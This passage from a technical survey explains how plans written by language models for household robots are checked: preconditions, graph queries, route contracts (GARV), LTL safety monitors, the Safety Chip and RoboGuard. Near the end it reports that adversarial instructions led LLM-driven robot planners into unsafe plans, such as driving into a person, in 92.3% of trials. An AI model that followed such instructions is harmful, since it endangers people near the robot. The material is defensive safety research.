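With the door open early, toggle_on now fails, so the plan needs a close action first. After that, step 6 fails because the door is closed again. The plan that passes has eleven actions:

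| Action | Facts needed | Graph change |
|---|---|---|
| goto(kitchen) | kitchen exists; the hall leads to it | robot is in the kitchen |
| open(microwave_1), added | door is closed; power is off; hand is empty | door is open |
| pick_up(cup_1, kitchen_table) | cup_1 is on kitchen_table; hand is empty | robot holds cup_1 |
| fill(cup_1, sink_1) | sink_1 works; robot holds cup_1 | cup_1 contains water |
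| put_in(cup_1, microwave_1) | robot holds cup_1; door is open | cup_1 is in microwave_1; hand is empty |
| close(microwave_1), added | door is open; hand is empty | door is closed |
| toggle_on(microwave_1) | door is closed; power is off | power is on; water is warm |
| toggle_off(microwave_1), added | power is on | power is off |
| open(microwave_1), added | door is closed; power is off; hand is empty | door is open |
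| pick_up(cup_1, microwave_1) | cup_1 is in microwave_1; door is open; hand is empty | robot holds cup_1 |
| goto(living_room) | living_room exists; a way leads there | robot is in the living room |

The second open action is easy to forget because the plan already has one. *LOGIV* describes a method that shows why it is needed. After a plan passes, the software searches backwards from each precondition for the nearest earlier action that made it true and whose effect was not undone in between. The last pick_up requires an open door. The close action undid the first open action, so this pick_up depends on the second.

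This plan would still fail in Wang and colleagues' system because the robot walks away from an open microwave. The system also checks whether the robot has closed every container it opened and switched off potentially dangerous appliances. A one-handed robot would have to put the cup down before closing the microwave, which adds at least three more actions.

The spoon is also still in the cup, because none of the preconditions in the table concerns metal.

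### Why the starting graph gives wrong verdicts

The validator keeps a working copy of the graph so that it can check each action against the state left by the actions before it. If it tested all eleven actions against the graph as it stood at the start, the robot would still be in the hall, so every action in the kitchen would fail and only the two goto actions would pass. The validator would then reject a plan that works.

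Checking each step against the starting graph can also let a faulty plan pass. Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen and the planner leaves out close(microwave_1). The microwave door is then open when the plan reaches toggle_on, but the test passes because the door is closed in the starting graph.

A simpler alternative is to check only that each action can follow the one before it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a graph for this to guide the planner in *MoMaStage*, a system for mobile robots that handle objects. The graph's nodes are the robot's skills, and a link means that one skill can come directly after another. They found the graph useful for writing plans but not sufficient for checking them, because every link in a plan can be valid while the accumulated changes to the robot's state make the plan impossible. For example, a robot may plan to pick up a plate with its left hand,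 drive to the counter and pick up a cup with the same hand. Driving can follow picking up, and picking up can follow driving, but the plan fails because the hand is still holding the plate from two actions earlier.

### Checks written as database queries

If the graph is in a database, each test can be a query. Qi and colleagues give an example that checks whether a cup is on the kitchen table. It is in Cypher, the query language of Neo4j, and its main part is this pattern:

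```
MATCH (obj:Object {name: 'cup'})
      -[:LOCATED_AT]->
      (loc:Location {name: 'kitchen_table'})
```

The round brackets describe nodes, and the square brackets describe a link. The database searches for an object named "cup", a location named "kitchen_table" and a LOCATED_AT link from the first to the second. If it finds all three, it returns the two names, and the check passes. Otherwise it returns nothing.

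An empty result can have several causes. The cup may be somewhere else, the kitchen may have no cup, or the graph may use another name for the table. To explain its verdict, a validator needs further queries to tell these apart, starting with one that returns the cup's location.

The query also reads the stored graph, which Qi and colleagues update only after the robot has acted. The graph therefore gives the cup's correct location for the first pickup but not for the second, when the cup should be in the microwave. One solution is to open a database transaction, write each action's effects to the graph during the check, and roll back the changes at the end. Another is to load the relevant part of the graph into memory and do the whole check there.

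A more serious problem is that the planner writes these queries itself, so it is likely to omit the ones that are most needed. If it left out the step of opening a door because it didn't account for the door, it is likely to leave out the query about the door as well. It will more reliably query the things it did account for, where its plan was less likely to be wrong.

Fixed code avoids this. For pick_up, a programmer writes the queries once, with blanks for the object and the support:

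- does the object exist?
- does the support exist?
- is the object on or in the support?
- if the support has a door, is it open?
- can the robot grip the object?
- is the hand empty?

Whenever a plan contains pick_up, the code fills in the blanks in all six queries and runs them. A person can confirm from the log that every query ran.

Somebody must write the definitions, and a condition missing from a definition goes unchecked in every plan. But this is much easier to fix, because one correction covers all later plans, whereas a language model may include a query one time and leave it out the next. Writing the definitions is also a modest amount of work, since the action set that Qi and colleagues list in their appendix has about 25 actions, from "open" and "grab" to "sweep".

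For larger action sets, software can derive some of the rules from records of past runs. *SAGE* tested rules derived this way for ALFWorld, another household simulation, and they scored 0.89 on held-out data. That is good for a first draft, but a person should review the rules before a robot relies on them.

Language models may still help here with unusual requests that raise questions no template covers. They can add queries to the fixed set, as long as they can't remove any.

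### What the validator added in HVR

Petruzzellis and colleagues ran the fullest test of a validator like this on kitchen tasks. Their system, HVR, combines retrieval of facts from the graph with hierarchical planning and verification. The language model writes the broad steps first, then expands each into a block of basic actions. The validator checks both the broad steps and the blocks, and returns any error to the model for correction.

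The PDDL-style definitions of the basic actions can combine conditions with "and" and "or", and can use "when" to make an effect depend on the situation. Before the validator runs, a fixed rule inserts any missing navigation steps, so a plan to pick up a tomato first sends the robot to the tomato. The validator then checks the plan step by step and, if an action fails, reports that action and the condition it violated.

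The team tested the system in AI2-THOR on 12 types of kitchen task. The shortest, serving wine, takes 8 steps in the reference plan, and the longest takes 41 steps with 10 objects. Their main measure, plan correctness, is the share of the reference plan that the generated plan completes before its first wrong step. They switched the components on and off to see what each one contributed:

| Components | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Phi-3-mini |
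|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 17.7% | 11.8% |
| Retrieval | 23.7% | 17.7% |
| Retrieval and verification | 30.2% | 19.9% |
| Hierarchy and retrieval | 49.0% | 54.3% |
| Hierarchy and verification | 85.3% | 18.6% |
| All three | 94.2% | 59.7% |

Adding verification to the other two components raised correctness by 45 points with Gemini but only 5 points with Phi-3, probably because "verification" here includes correction. A validator can identify the failed condition equally well for either model, but the model has to use the validator's message to correct the plan. After correction, the share of blocks that passed rose from 16% to 80% with Gemini, and only from 27% to 37% with Phi-3.

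The hierarchy also matters, since verification without it added less than 7 points for either model. Perhaps an error in a block of five actions is easier to correct than one in a plan of forty.

Passing the validator did not guarantee that a plan was correct. With hierarchy and verification but no retrieval, every step of Gemini's final plans passed, yet correctness was 85.3%. Presumably some of these plans could run but did something other than what the task asked for.

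The gap was wider when the request was open-ended. This configuration scored 88.2% when the task was to warm water in the microwave and 52.9% when the robot could choose any method, while the full system scored 100% and 88.9%. Each result comes from a single task, so the evidence is limited, but it is relevant to the kitchen example, where the request also leaves the method open.

The corrected plans were longer than the reference plans. With all three components, Gemini's plans averaged 109% more steps and Phi-3's 203% more, compared with 32% and 124% without verification. For frying an egg, the reference plan has 16 steps and the generated one has 32, partly because the robot puts the cracked egg on the countertop and then has to pick it up again. Petruzzellis and colleagues suspect that such extra steps also cause problems in execution. Even for correct plans, the simulator carried out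 only about 95% of the actions.

These results measure whether plans are correct, not whether they are safe. The reference plans don't test whether the robot avoids hazards, so a plan that followed its reference exactly but also heated a metal spoon along the way would score 100%. Both models date from 2024, and a stronger planner leaves fewer errors for a validator to catch, so the gain may well be smaller today.

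### When the software guesses the action

HVR's similarity matching works against its validator because it always produces a valid action. After matching the verb and the objects separately, the software lists every valid combination of action and objects and picks the one closest in meaning.

Replacing an unknown action with its closest match helps when the planner writes "grab" and the robot's action is called pick_up. But the planner might also write check(microwave_1), meaning that the robot should look inside. The kitchen example has no check action, and the closest match might be open(microwave_1) or toggle_on(microwave_1). If it is toggle_on, the validator finds the door closed and the power off, so it passes the action. Using an action that doesn't exist is a fairly harmless mistake, but the software has turned it into a valid step that nobody intended.

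The validator can't catch this because the replacement happens before validation. The second and third steps of the routine, which match the action and ground the names, should therefore use the planner's original words. A fixed list of synonyms can cover "grab" and similar cases. Any other unmatched word should be treated as a failure and returned to the planner with an explanation, for example that the action set has no "check" action.

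### Checking the links between objects

The validator in *VeriGraph* tracks less than HVR's. Its scene graph normally has two relations, "in" and "on", and the main constraint is that the robot must clear an object before moving it. The planner proposes about three actions at a time. The validator applies them to the graph until one violates a constraint, then sends the planner the error and the current state of the graph.

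Ekpo and colleagues compared this with having the same model, GPT-4, write the whole plan at once without any checks. The scenes had three to seven objects, and a plan succeeded if the final graph matched the goal. For stacking, where the goal was any single pile of blocks, the success rate rose from 0.35 to 0.65. For rearranging objects to match a picture, the rate rose from 0.67 to 0.86 with blocks and from 0.50 to 0.55 with kitchen objects. For tangram puzzles, it stayed at 0.72, which is unsurprising because each puzzle takes only one move, leaving no sequence to check.

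When the task was given as a written instruction, success fell from 0.73 to 0.65. The authors attribute this drop partly to errors in the scene graphs, which can make the check miss a violation. When they supplied correct graphs, nearly all the plans succeeded. Unlike the version it was compared with, the checked version also plans in short stages with an updated graph each time, so some of the improvement on stacking may come from that and not from the constraints.

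In the kitchen example, two relations are enough to find that the cup isn't on the shelf, but they can't represent a closed door. The constraint on moving objects might apply to things inside an object as well as things on top. If so, the robot would have to take the spoon out before lifting the cup. This would prevent the microwave accident by luck, but it would also stop the robot from carrying a cup of tea with a teaspoon in it.

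### Checking the robot's own state

Li and colleagues leave out nearly everything about the room. Their validator tracks three values: which region the robot is in, what its left gripper holds and what its right gripper holds. Each skill has a precondition on these values and a rule for changing them. If *c₀* is the state at the start, *sᵢ* is the *i*-th skill in the plan, and Δ(*sᵢ*) is that skill's rule for changing the state, the validator accepts the plan only if, for every *i*,

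*cᵢ₋₁* satisfies pre(*sᵢ*), and *cᵢ* = Δ(*sᵢ*)(*cᵢ₋₁*).

This is the same routine as before, but with a much smaller state. Each error includes the step and the value at fault, such as a left gripper that is already full when it is supposed to pick up a plate.

The results suggest that checking still helps recent models, at least small ones. On a grocery task with 12 parts, GPT-5.4 nano's first plan was right in 38% to 79% of episodes, depending on the set of skills. After checking and repair, the plan was right in 98% to 100% of episodes. A plan counted as right only if it matched the reference sequence exactly.

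A correct plan didn't guarantee that the robot finished the task. On a real two-armed robot, all ten plans for the hardest task passed the check, and the robot completed six. In the failures, an object ended up out of reach or the arm's controller got into a state it couldn't leave. The gap between correct plans and finished tasks was far larger in simulation. On a tidying task with 20 parts, one version of the system completed the first 16 in 2.7% of episodes, and a sequence written by a person, with no repair along the way, did so in 0.7%. When success rates are this low, the quality of the plan hardly matters because the robot keeps failing at the physical work.

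The small state makes the validator quick to set up on a new robot, but someone has to decide what the state can safely omit. Li and colleagues leave the state of doors and drawers to the software that carries out each skill. Their validator would therefore pass a plan that puts the cup into a closed microwave, and the robot would detect the closed door only when it reached the microwave.

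## Checking the route and other effects that an action hides

The corrected plan for warming water ends with goto(living_room). In the validator's working copy of the graph, this action moves the robot straight from the kitchen to the living room. The robot never enters the corridor there, so the validator can't detect a violation of a rule against entering the corridor while the floor is wet. The real robot has to drive through either the corridor or the hall, and the corridor route is 4 m shorter.

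Other actions can hide movement too. On some robots, an action such as inspect(cup_1) includes driving to the cup, so a plan with no goto can still take the robot through a forbidden place.

### A route query that excludes nothing

A validator can look for a safe route in the graph itself. The flawed route query from Qi and colleagues is meant to do this. It starts with this pattern:

```
MATCH path=(:Location {name: 'start_location'})
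      -[:CONNECTS_TO*]->
      (:Location {name: 'destination'})
```

The asterisk stands for one or more links. A filter should then remove the blocked routes:

```
WHERE NONE(rel IN relationships(path)
      WHERE type(rel) = 'HAS_OBSTACLE')
```

The Cypher manual confirms that this filter, as printed, can't remove anything. Neo4j's *Syntax and semantics* states that every link has exactly one type, and that a pattern naming a type matches only links of that type. According to *List functions*, relationships(path) returns only the links in the path, so the list that the filter checks never contains a HAS_OBSTACLE link. *Predicate functions* defines none() as true when no item in the list meets the condition, so here it is always true.

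A nearly identical filter does work in an example in Neo4j's *MATCH*, a query for the shortest path between the actors Charlie Sheen and Martin Sheen that contains no FATHER links. The query's pattern doesn't specify a link type, so without the filter, paths could include FATHER links.

Removing CONNECTS_TO from the robot's query wouldn't be enough, though, because a path through the corridor doesn't follow a link from the corridor to a chair standing in it. The printed query would give correct answers if the robot's software deleted the CONNECTS_TO link whenever it found an obstacle, but then the filter would be unnecessary.

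### Testing the places along the path

The wet floor is an attribute of the corridor, so a corrected query has to test places as well as links. This version uses the attributes "passage" and "floor" from the schema for the kitchen:

```
MATCH path = (:Location {name: 'kitchen'})
      -[:CONNECTS_TO*..6]-
      (:Location {name: 'living_room'})
WHERE all(place IN nodes(path)[1..]
      WHERE place.passage = 'clear'
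        AND place.floor = 'dry')
RETURN path AS SafePath
```

The function nodes(path) lists the places in the order the path visits them. The [1..] after it skips the starting place, because otherwise the query would find no route for a robot already standing on a wet floor. The pattern has no arrowhead, so the query can follow a link in either direction even if the graph stores it in only one. The 6 limits the length of the search. If the graph lists the hall and the living room as clear and dry, the query returns the route through the hall and leaves out the one through the corridor.

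The filter could also use none(... place.floor = 'wet'), but this version would accept a corridor that no camera has checked if the graph stores its floor as "unknown", which the all() version would reject. Both versions treat a missing value the same way. Neo4j's *Refining results* notes that the database doesn't store empty properties, so an unrecorded floor comes back as null and both filters drop the path.

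### A safe route may not be the one the robot takes

Even the corrected query checks only whether a safe route exists. It finds the one through the hall, so the validator accepts goto(living_room). The navigation software then receives the same command, plans its own route and sends the robot down the corridor because that way is shorter.

A Cypher query can check one chosen route or look for any acceptable one, and the two forms are easy to confuse. Neo4j's *Shortest paths* gives a railway example in which the shortest route from Hartlebury to Cheltenham Spa goes through Bromsgrove. If the condition "not through Bromsgrove" comes after the pattern, the database picks the shortest route first and returns nothing, because that route breaks the condition. If the condition is inside the pattern, the database returns a longer route that avoids Bromsgrove.

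The first form is closer to what a validator needs, but only if the database returns the same route that the robot takes. The SHORTEST keyword finds the route with the fewest links, not the fewest metres. Both routes in the kitchen example have two links, and the database's choice between tied routes is "non-deterministic". The validator could therefore check the hall and pass the plan, while the robot, which chooses its route by distance in metres, drives down the corridor.

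### GARV and the action contract

*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) checks all the routes that the navigation software might take. It needs a graph of places, a task plan, a monitor and an action contract. The monitor is a small state machine that reads events in order and reports when they break a safety rule. The rule can be written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about sequences.

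The new part is the action contract, which describes every movement and event that the robot's software may produce for each action and starting place. The contract for goto(living_room) from the kitchen contains one route if the software always uses the same one, and several if the route can vary. The contract for an inspect action includes the drive to the object if the software's documentation describes it. An unknown movement leaves the case unresolved unless the contract makes a cautious allowance for it.

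Let Tr(π) be the set of all event sequences that the contract allows for a plan π, and let φ be the safety rule. The plan is safe relative to the contract if

τ ⊨ φ for every τ in Tr(π),

which means that every one of those sequences obeys the rule.

To test this, GARV searches combinations (*v*, *q*, *i*), where *v* is the robot's place, *q* is the monitor's state and *i* is the position in the plan of the current action. The search works like this:

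1. Start from the robot's first place, with the monitor in its initial state and *i* = 1.
2. Take each movement that the contract allows for action *i* from place *v*, and send the resulting event to the monitor.
3. If the monitor reports a broken rule, record the route so far as a counterexample and stop following it.
4. Otherwise, add the new combination to the list, with *i* raised by one if the action is complete.
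5. Continue until the list contains no unexplored combinations.

There are at most |V||Q|(*m* + 1) combinations, where |V| is the number of places, |Q| the number of monitor states and *m* the number of actions. The extra 1 is for the finished plan. The search explores each combination only once, however many routes lead to it, so it stays within this limit even when the number of possible routes grows far faster than the number of places.

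### The kitchen plan in GARV

The kitchen example has four places: kitchen, hall, corridor and living room. A monitor for the rule "never enter a place with a wet floor" has two states, one for when the rule still holds and one for when it has been broken. The original seven-action plan has at most 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 combinations, and the corrected eleven-action plan has at most 96.

The search reaches only ten of the 64 combinations if the contract allows only the direct way from the hall to the kitchen but both ways from the kitchen to the living room. The robot starts in the hall, goes to the kitchen and stays there until the seventh action, which accounts for seven combinations. The search then splits at goto(living_room). One branch enters the corridor, which puts the monitor in its broken state, so the search records the route and ends that branch. The other branch goes through the hall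 to the living room and completes the plan.

GARV reaches this point even though the seven-action plan names the wrong shelf and an invented jug, because none of GARV's three values records where a cup is. GARV adds to the step-by-step precondition check but can't replace it.

The result depends on how the navigation software behaves:

| Navigation software | Routes in the contract | GARV's output |
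|---|---|---|
| always avoids wet floors | hall | certified safe |
| always takes the shortest route in metres | corridor | not certified, with the corridor route as a counterexample |
| may take either route | corridor, hall | not certified, with the same counterexample |
| follows whichever route it is given | corridor, hall | a safe refinement: the route through the hall |
| finds both ways blocked | none | infeasible |

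A safe refinement is a detailed route that keeps the plan's actions and their destinations but breaks no rule. GARV finds the one that minimizes a measure such as distance, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. It offers a route only when the navigation software can be made to follow it.

If the software accepts only destinations, changing the plan may achieve the same thing. In this kitchen, goto(hall) followed by goto(living_room) would keep the robot out of the corridor, because the shortest route for each action is the direct one. The validator would still have to check the new plan.

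### The conditions of the guarantee

Das and colleagues prove a theorem about these outputs, and each part of it has its own conditions:

- A certificate guarantees that the rule holds in every execution the contract represents, provided that the contract includes everything the robot's software can do and the monitor recognises every violation of the rule exactly.
- GARV finds a counterexample exactly when a violation is possible, provided that the contract also includes nothing the software can't do.
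- A safe refinement obeys the rule and has the lowest cost of all the safe ones, provided that the robot can be made to follow it.

The first condition is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose the navigation software normally avoids wet floors, so the contract lists only the hall. If a chair blocks the hall, the software might reroute the robot through the corridor as a last resort. The certificate would then be worthless, even though every fact in the graph was correct when GARV issued it. Das and colleagues list other causes of the same failure, including a missing link, an outdated graph and an undocumented effect of an action.

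Listing every path in the graph would avoid such omissions, but the validator would then reject plans because of routes the robot would never take. Someone has to find out how the navigation software chooses routes, including what it does when one is blocked.

### What the tests found

For the first test, Das and colleagues wrote 28 cases by hand, with no language model involved. In 12 of them, the route went through a forbidden construction area that the plan didn't mention. A monitor that read only the listed actions accepted all 12 plans. After GARV expanded the actions into routes, the same monitor rejected all 12. The monitor also handled the 16 controls as expected, accepting 14 safe plans and rejecting two that named the construction area.

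The team planted the hazards and fixed the rule for choosing routes, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the software works as designed. It doesn't show how often real plans hide a hazard. The extra events added very little time to the monitor's checks. The average number of events per plan rose from 1.21 to 2.86, and the average check time rose from 0.54 to 0.69 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to work out the routes.

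The second test is more informative because a language-model planner called SPINE wrote the plans, and the rules came from RoboGuard, a separate safety system. The 14 cases, each run once, turned out as follows:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| the route went through the construction area, but the plan didn't mention it | 2 |
| the plan named the construction area, so the ordinary check rejected it | 2 |
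| safe before and after expansion | 5 |
| interface error, no verdict | 5 |

In the first two cases, the only route to the laboratory went through the construction area. One of the plans was just goto(laboratory). RoboGuard had correctly produced a rule against entering the construction area, and the graph showed that the route went through it, but the monitor accepted the plan because it received no event for that area. In the two cases that the ordinary check caught, SPINE had listed the construction area as a stop on the way. A planner may therefore include the route in one plan and omit it from the next.

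All five interface errors involved inspect actions. SPINE gave each action an object and a question, but the checker expected a single value. Das and colleagues rightly leave these cases out of the safety results, but a robot still needs a policy for them. The safe policy is to treat a missing verdict as a rejection. The format mismatch affected more plans than hidden hazards did, though there are too few cases for the proportions to mean much.

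The remaining tests used simulated graphs without a planner. In 16 designed cases, GARV gave the results the team had specified in advance. One case has two equally short routes, only one of them safe, much like the kitchen when the software counts links. If the software happens to choose the safe route, a check of that route alone passes, but GARV does not certify the plan because the other route is also allowed. In another case, every shortest route is safe, but allowing one extra link in the contract admits an unsafe route. In all 160 comparisons on 40 small graphs, GARV's results also matched those of a program that listed every route.

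To test GARV on larger maps, Das and colleagues generated 30 graphs with 25, 49 or 100 places and put a forbidden place on the shortest route in each. They tested each graph three times, allowing detours at most zero, two or four links longer than the shortest route. GARV found a safe route in 72 of the 90 evaluations, and no safe route existed within the limit in the other 18. It found one in 17 of the 30 graphs with no extra links, 27 with two and 28 with four. The search was fast, taking a median of about 2 milliseconds even with 100 places and four extra links.

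However, Das and colleagues got equally good results with a much simpler method, which deletes the forbidden place from the graph and runs an ordinary shortest-path search on the rest. In all 90 evaluations, this method agreed with GARV on whether a safe route existed and how many links it had. GARV is therefore not needed to find a detour for a rule like "stay out of the wet corridor". The corrected Cypher query does much the same as deletion, because it leaves out every path that includes an unsafe place.

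Unlike deletion, GARV can test whether every route the software might take is safe, and it can handle rules that depend on what the robot has already done. In one of the designed cases, the robot may enter an area only after it has visited a checkpoint. Deleting the area would block the route permanently, but the monitor can record the visit and then allow the robot in. The evidence for such rules is more limited, consisting of this case and 80 of the comparisons on small graphs.

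None of these tests used a real robot. The graphs never changed during a run, and the simulation left out errors in the robot's cameras and in its estimate of its own position. The tests also did not check whether real navigation software stays on the route it is given, and a refinement is safe only if the software does this.

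## Writing safety rules and checking them against the whole plan

In the eleven-action plan for warming water, every precondition holds and the end state matches the goal, but the robot heats a metal spoon. Preventing this requires a safety rule, which states what the robot must never do or bring about, even when the action is physically possible.

The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* distinguishes action safety (physical feasibility and constraints), decision safety (whether an action is appropriate in its context) and human-centred safety (whether it fits people's intentions and norms). The spoon is a matter of decision safety, since toggle_on(microwave_1) is appropriate in most contexts.

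### Four forms of rule

It helps to sort rules by what the validator has to read in order to test them:

| Form | Example | What the validator reads |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | no metal in a running microwave | the graph after each action |
| Conditional prohibition | never hand anything over while holding a knife | the next action, and the graph before it |
| Ordering rule | switch the hob off before leaving the kitchen | the sequence so far, and how the plan ends |
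| Numeric limit | stay below a set speed near people | measurements taken while the robot moves |

Testing a safety rule on the graph from before an action can give a different result from testing it on the graph from after. Suppose the robot is holding a knife and the plan contains hand_over(knife_1, person_1). The robot's hand is empty after that action, so a validator that tests the knife rule on the later graph finds no violation.

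Adding conditions to a safety rule can keep it from blocking safe actions. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) uses rules such as "never touch a person while holding a knife" instead of "never touch a person". The broader rule would stop a care robot from helping anyone out of a chair.

A validator can't check most numeric limits from a task plan. The action goto(living_room) doesn't specify a speed, so the software that drives the wheels has to enforce any speed limit. If goto accepted a maximum speed as an argument, the validator could reject a value that is too high for a room with people in it, but it couldn't confirm that the robot would stay within that value.

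### The microwave rule as a query and as a formula

As a condition on the graph, the rule against metal is a query that should return nothing:

```
MATCH (x:Object)-[:IN*]->(m:Microwave {power: 'on'})
WHERE coalesce(x.material, 'unknown')
      IN ['metal', 'unknown']
RETURN x, m
```

The query follows chains of IN links, so it finds a spoon in a cup inside a microwave. The function coalesce replaces a missing material with "unknown", which the rule treats as dangerous. The query can't find a spoon that nobody has recorded, so the validator must also check the attribute "contents inspected".

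LTL expresses the same rule as a formula about a sequence of moments. Its building blocks are propositions, which are true or false at each moment, and it joins them with "not" (!), "and" (&), "implies" (->) and a few operators for time:

- G p: p is true now and at every later moment
- F p: p is true now or at some later moment
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true

The microwave rule needs only the first of these operators:

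```
G !(metal_inside & on)
```

Here "on" means that microwave_1 is running, and "metal_inside" means that it contains something made of metal or an unknown material. The formula doesn't refer to spoons or cups. After each action, the validator uses its working copy of the graph to work out whether each proposition is true.

Standard software can turn such a formula into a monitor. Like the one for wet floors, it has two states, here called "holding" and "broken", and it moves to "broken" for good if both propositions are true at the same moment. Here is the eleven-action plan, starting with the spoon in the cup:

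| Action | metal_inside | on | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(kitchen) | false | false | holding |
| open(microwave_1) | false | false | holding |
| pick_up(cup_1, kitchen_table) | false | false | holding |
| fill(cup_1, sink_1) | false | false | holding |
| put_in(cup_1, microwave_1) | true | false | holding |
| close(microwave_1) | true | false | holding |
| toggle_on(microwave_1) | true | true | broken |

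The validator rejects the plan at the seventh action, and the remaining four can't change that result. Taking the spoon out of the cup first adds two actions, pick_up(spoon_1, cup_1) and one that puts the spoon down on the table. The robot has only one hand, so it has to do both before it lifts the cup. The plan then passes if the graph lists a safe material for the cup itself.

For a forbidden state, the monitor does no more than the query would if the validator ran it after every action. Ordering rules are where it becomes useful, because they need a memory. The microwave in this kitchen won't open while it is running, so the preconditions already force the robot to switch it off. A hob has no such lock, and the rule for it might be:

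```
G (hob_on -> (in_kitchen U !hob_on))
```

Whenever the hob is on, the robot must stay in the kitchen until the hob is off. The monitor has a third state, "waiting", which applies while the hob is on. If the robot leaves the kitchen in this state, it breaks the rule.

With this formula, the validator rejects every plan if a person is cooking while the robot is in the hall. The hob is on and the robot is not in the kitchen, so the rule is broken before the plan starts. The rule should apply only after the robot's own toggle_on(hob_1).

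LTL was designed for sequences that never end, so the end of a plan needs care too. A plan that finishes with the robot in the kitchen and the hob on leaves the monitor in "waiting". *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) uses a sensible convention. During the plan, the monitor only needs to be able to reach an acceptable state, but when the robot stops, the monitor must be in one.

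### Grounding a general rule in one kitchen

The microwave query needs no separate grounding step because it covers every object and every microwave. If the monitor needs formulas with named objects, a program can write one for each combination, so three microwaves and 20 metal objects produce 60 formulas. Taheri and colleagues avoid such lists by using a variable in the rule, as in "never touch a person if you are holding knife_X (X = 1, 2)".

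Vaguer rules are harder to ground. Taheri and colleagues start from six principles, which are the same for every setting:

- respect people's privacy
- respect their property and spaces
- never physically harm anyone
- never create or ignore a hazardous condition
- handle objects carefully
- keep pathways and exits clear

No query can look up "a hazardous condition", so a language model reads the principles, the scene and the robot's skills, and writes concrete rules for that scene. It writes the rules before it receives the user's instruction, so the instruction can't influence them.

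A program applies each rule to every object of the right class, but it can't detect a hazard that no rule covers. A language model may flag the spoon in the microwave without any rule about microwaves, but it may also miss it.

### The Safety Chip

The Safety Chip, which Yang and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2024, is an early system of this kind for robots that use language models. A designer writes constraints in English, such as "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it." A language model translates each one into LTL, and an expert confirms the formula, which is easier than writing it from scratch. The software joins the formulas with a logical "and", then turns the result into a monitor. The planner proposes one action at a time, and the monitor blocks any action that would break a constraint.

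The team tested this on 20 tasks in a simulated home, with one to five constraints per task. In one set of tests the constraints concerned only the order of entering rooms, and in the other they also covered objects:

| Planner | Safe (rooms) | Successful (rooms) | Safe (objects) | Successful (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no constraints | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| constraints in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
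| Safety Chip, formulas unconfirmed | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety Chip, formulas confirmed | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The 100% result is almost guaranteed, because the same formulas blocked the actions and defined what counted as a violation, and the monitor read each object's true state from the simulator. The results without the expert are more informative because they show the effects of translation errors. These errors let some violations through and also made the robot fail more tasks, since a wrong formula can block a harmless action.

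On a real Spot robot, with up to ten constraints for each of two tasks, the Safety Chip again had no violations and completed 98% of the tasks. When the constraints were only in the prompt, the planner was safe in 34% of runs, and in none of the runs with more than five constraints. All the experiments used GPT-4 from June 2023, and newer models probably follow long lists of constraints better, so this comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The need for someone to confirm the formulas depends less on which planner is used.

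### How RoboGuard writes and applies its rules

The Safety Chip needs a person to write specific constraints for each setting, while RoboGuard needs only general rules. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues presented RoboGuard in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), which *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* published in 2026.

Before the robot starts, a designer supplies the rules and a description of the robot's actions. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot runs, RoboGuard receives the robot's scene graph, which contains regions and objects. Links show which regions the robot can drive between and which objects it can reach from each region.

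A separate language model reads the rules and the graph and writes the LTL constraints. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" model because it never receives the user's instruction, so nobody can use that instruction to make it drop a rule. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, argues that robots need layered, context-aware safeguards because people can trick them into unsafe actions.

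For each rule, the trusted model reasons step by step in text and then gives its constraints with a reason for each. If region_1 is a construction area, the constraint might be G(!goto(region_1)). RoboGuard joins all the constraints into one formula:

φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾

Here φ⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for the constraints from the *i*-th rule, and ∧ means "and". The propositions in these formulas are actions applied to things in the graph. If a robot can only drive and its world has two regions, the only propositions are goto(region_1) and goto(region_2).

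The next stage, control synthesis, compares the plan with φ_safe:

1. Translate the plan into a sequence of propositions.
2. Turn φ_safe into an automaton, a state machine much like the monitor above.
3. Feed the sequence through the automaton.
4. If it ends in a safe state, return the plan.
5. Otherwise, return φ_safe in place of the plan.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe this stage as following the proposed plan as closely as safety allows. But the printed algorithm either keeps the whole plan or falls back on the safety specification alone, rather than removing only the unsafe step. In the kitchen, a single unsafe toggle_on would make the robot abandon the whole errand unless something else rewrote the plan.

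They also prove that the output satisfies φ_safe for any input plan. The proof does not establish whether φ_safe is the right specification, and that depends on the trusted model.

Building the formulas from actions alone also limits what they can express. There is no proposition for "metal inside the microwave", so the trusted model would have to state the rule in terms of actions, perhaps as `!toggle_on(microwave_1) U pick_up(spoon_1, cup_1)`. This formula requires every plan to take the spoon out of the cup, even one that only sends the robot to the hall.

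The trusted model's prompt has a similar problem. To stop the robot from blocking a region *a*, it gives the formula G(goto(a) -> F(!goto(a))), which is meant to make the robot move on. If each action counts as one moment, any other action that follows satisfies the formula, even inspecting a sign from the same spot in front of the fire exit. A proposition for the robot's location would avoid the problem.

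### What RoboGuard's tests showed

The tests used SPINE as the planner, with GPT-4o as both its language model and the trusted model. The harmful requests covered seven behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, entering a keep-out zone and driving into a person. Each behaviour had ten phrasings, for a total of 70 requests. The team ran each request in three settings (small indoor, large indoor and outdoor), with regions and objects added and removed at random, which gave 210 trials for each kind of instruction.

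When harmful requests were stated plainly, the planner almost always refused, and 1.3% of trials led to an unsafe plan. Adversarial instructions raised that rate to 92.3%, and RoboGuard reduced it to 2.3%, or about five of 210 trials. In the hardest test, where the adversarial instructions accounted for RoboGuard's constraints and graph, the rate with RoboGuard was 5.2%.

The automaton enforces whatever constraints it receives, so the remaining failures come from missing or wrong constraints. Ravichandran and colleagues mention rules about timing and about objects with two uses, such as a hammer, which can be a tool or a weapon.

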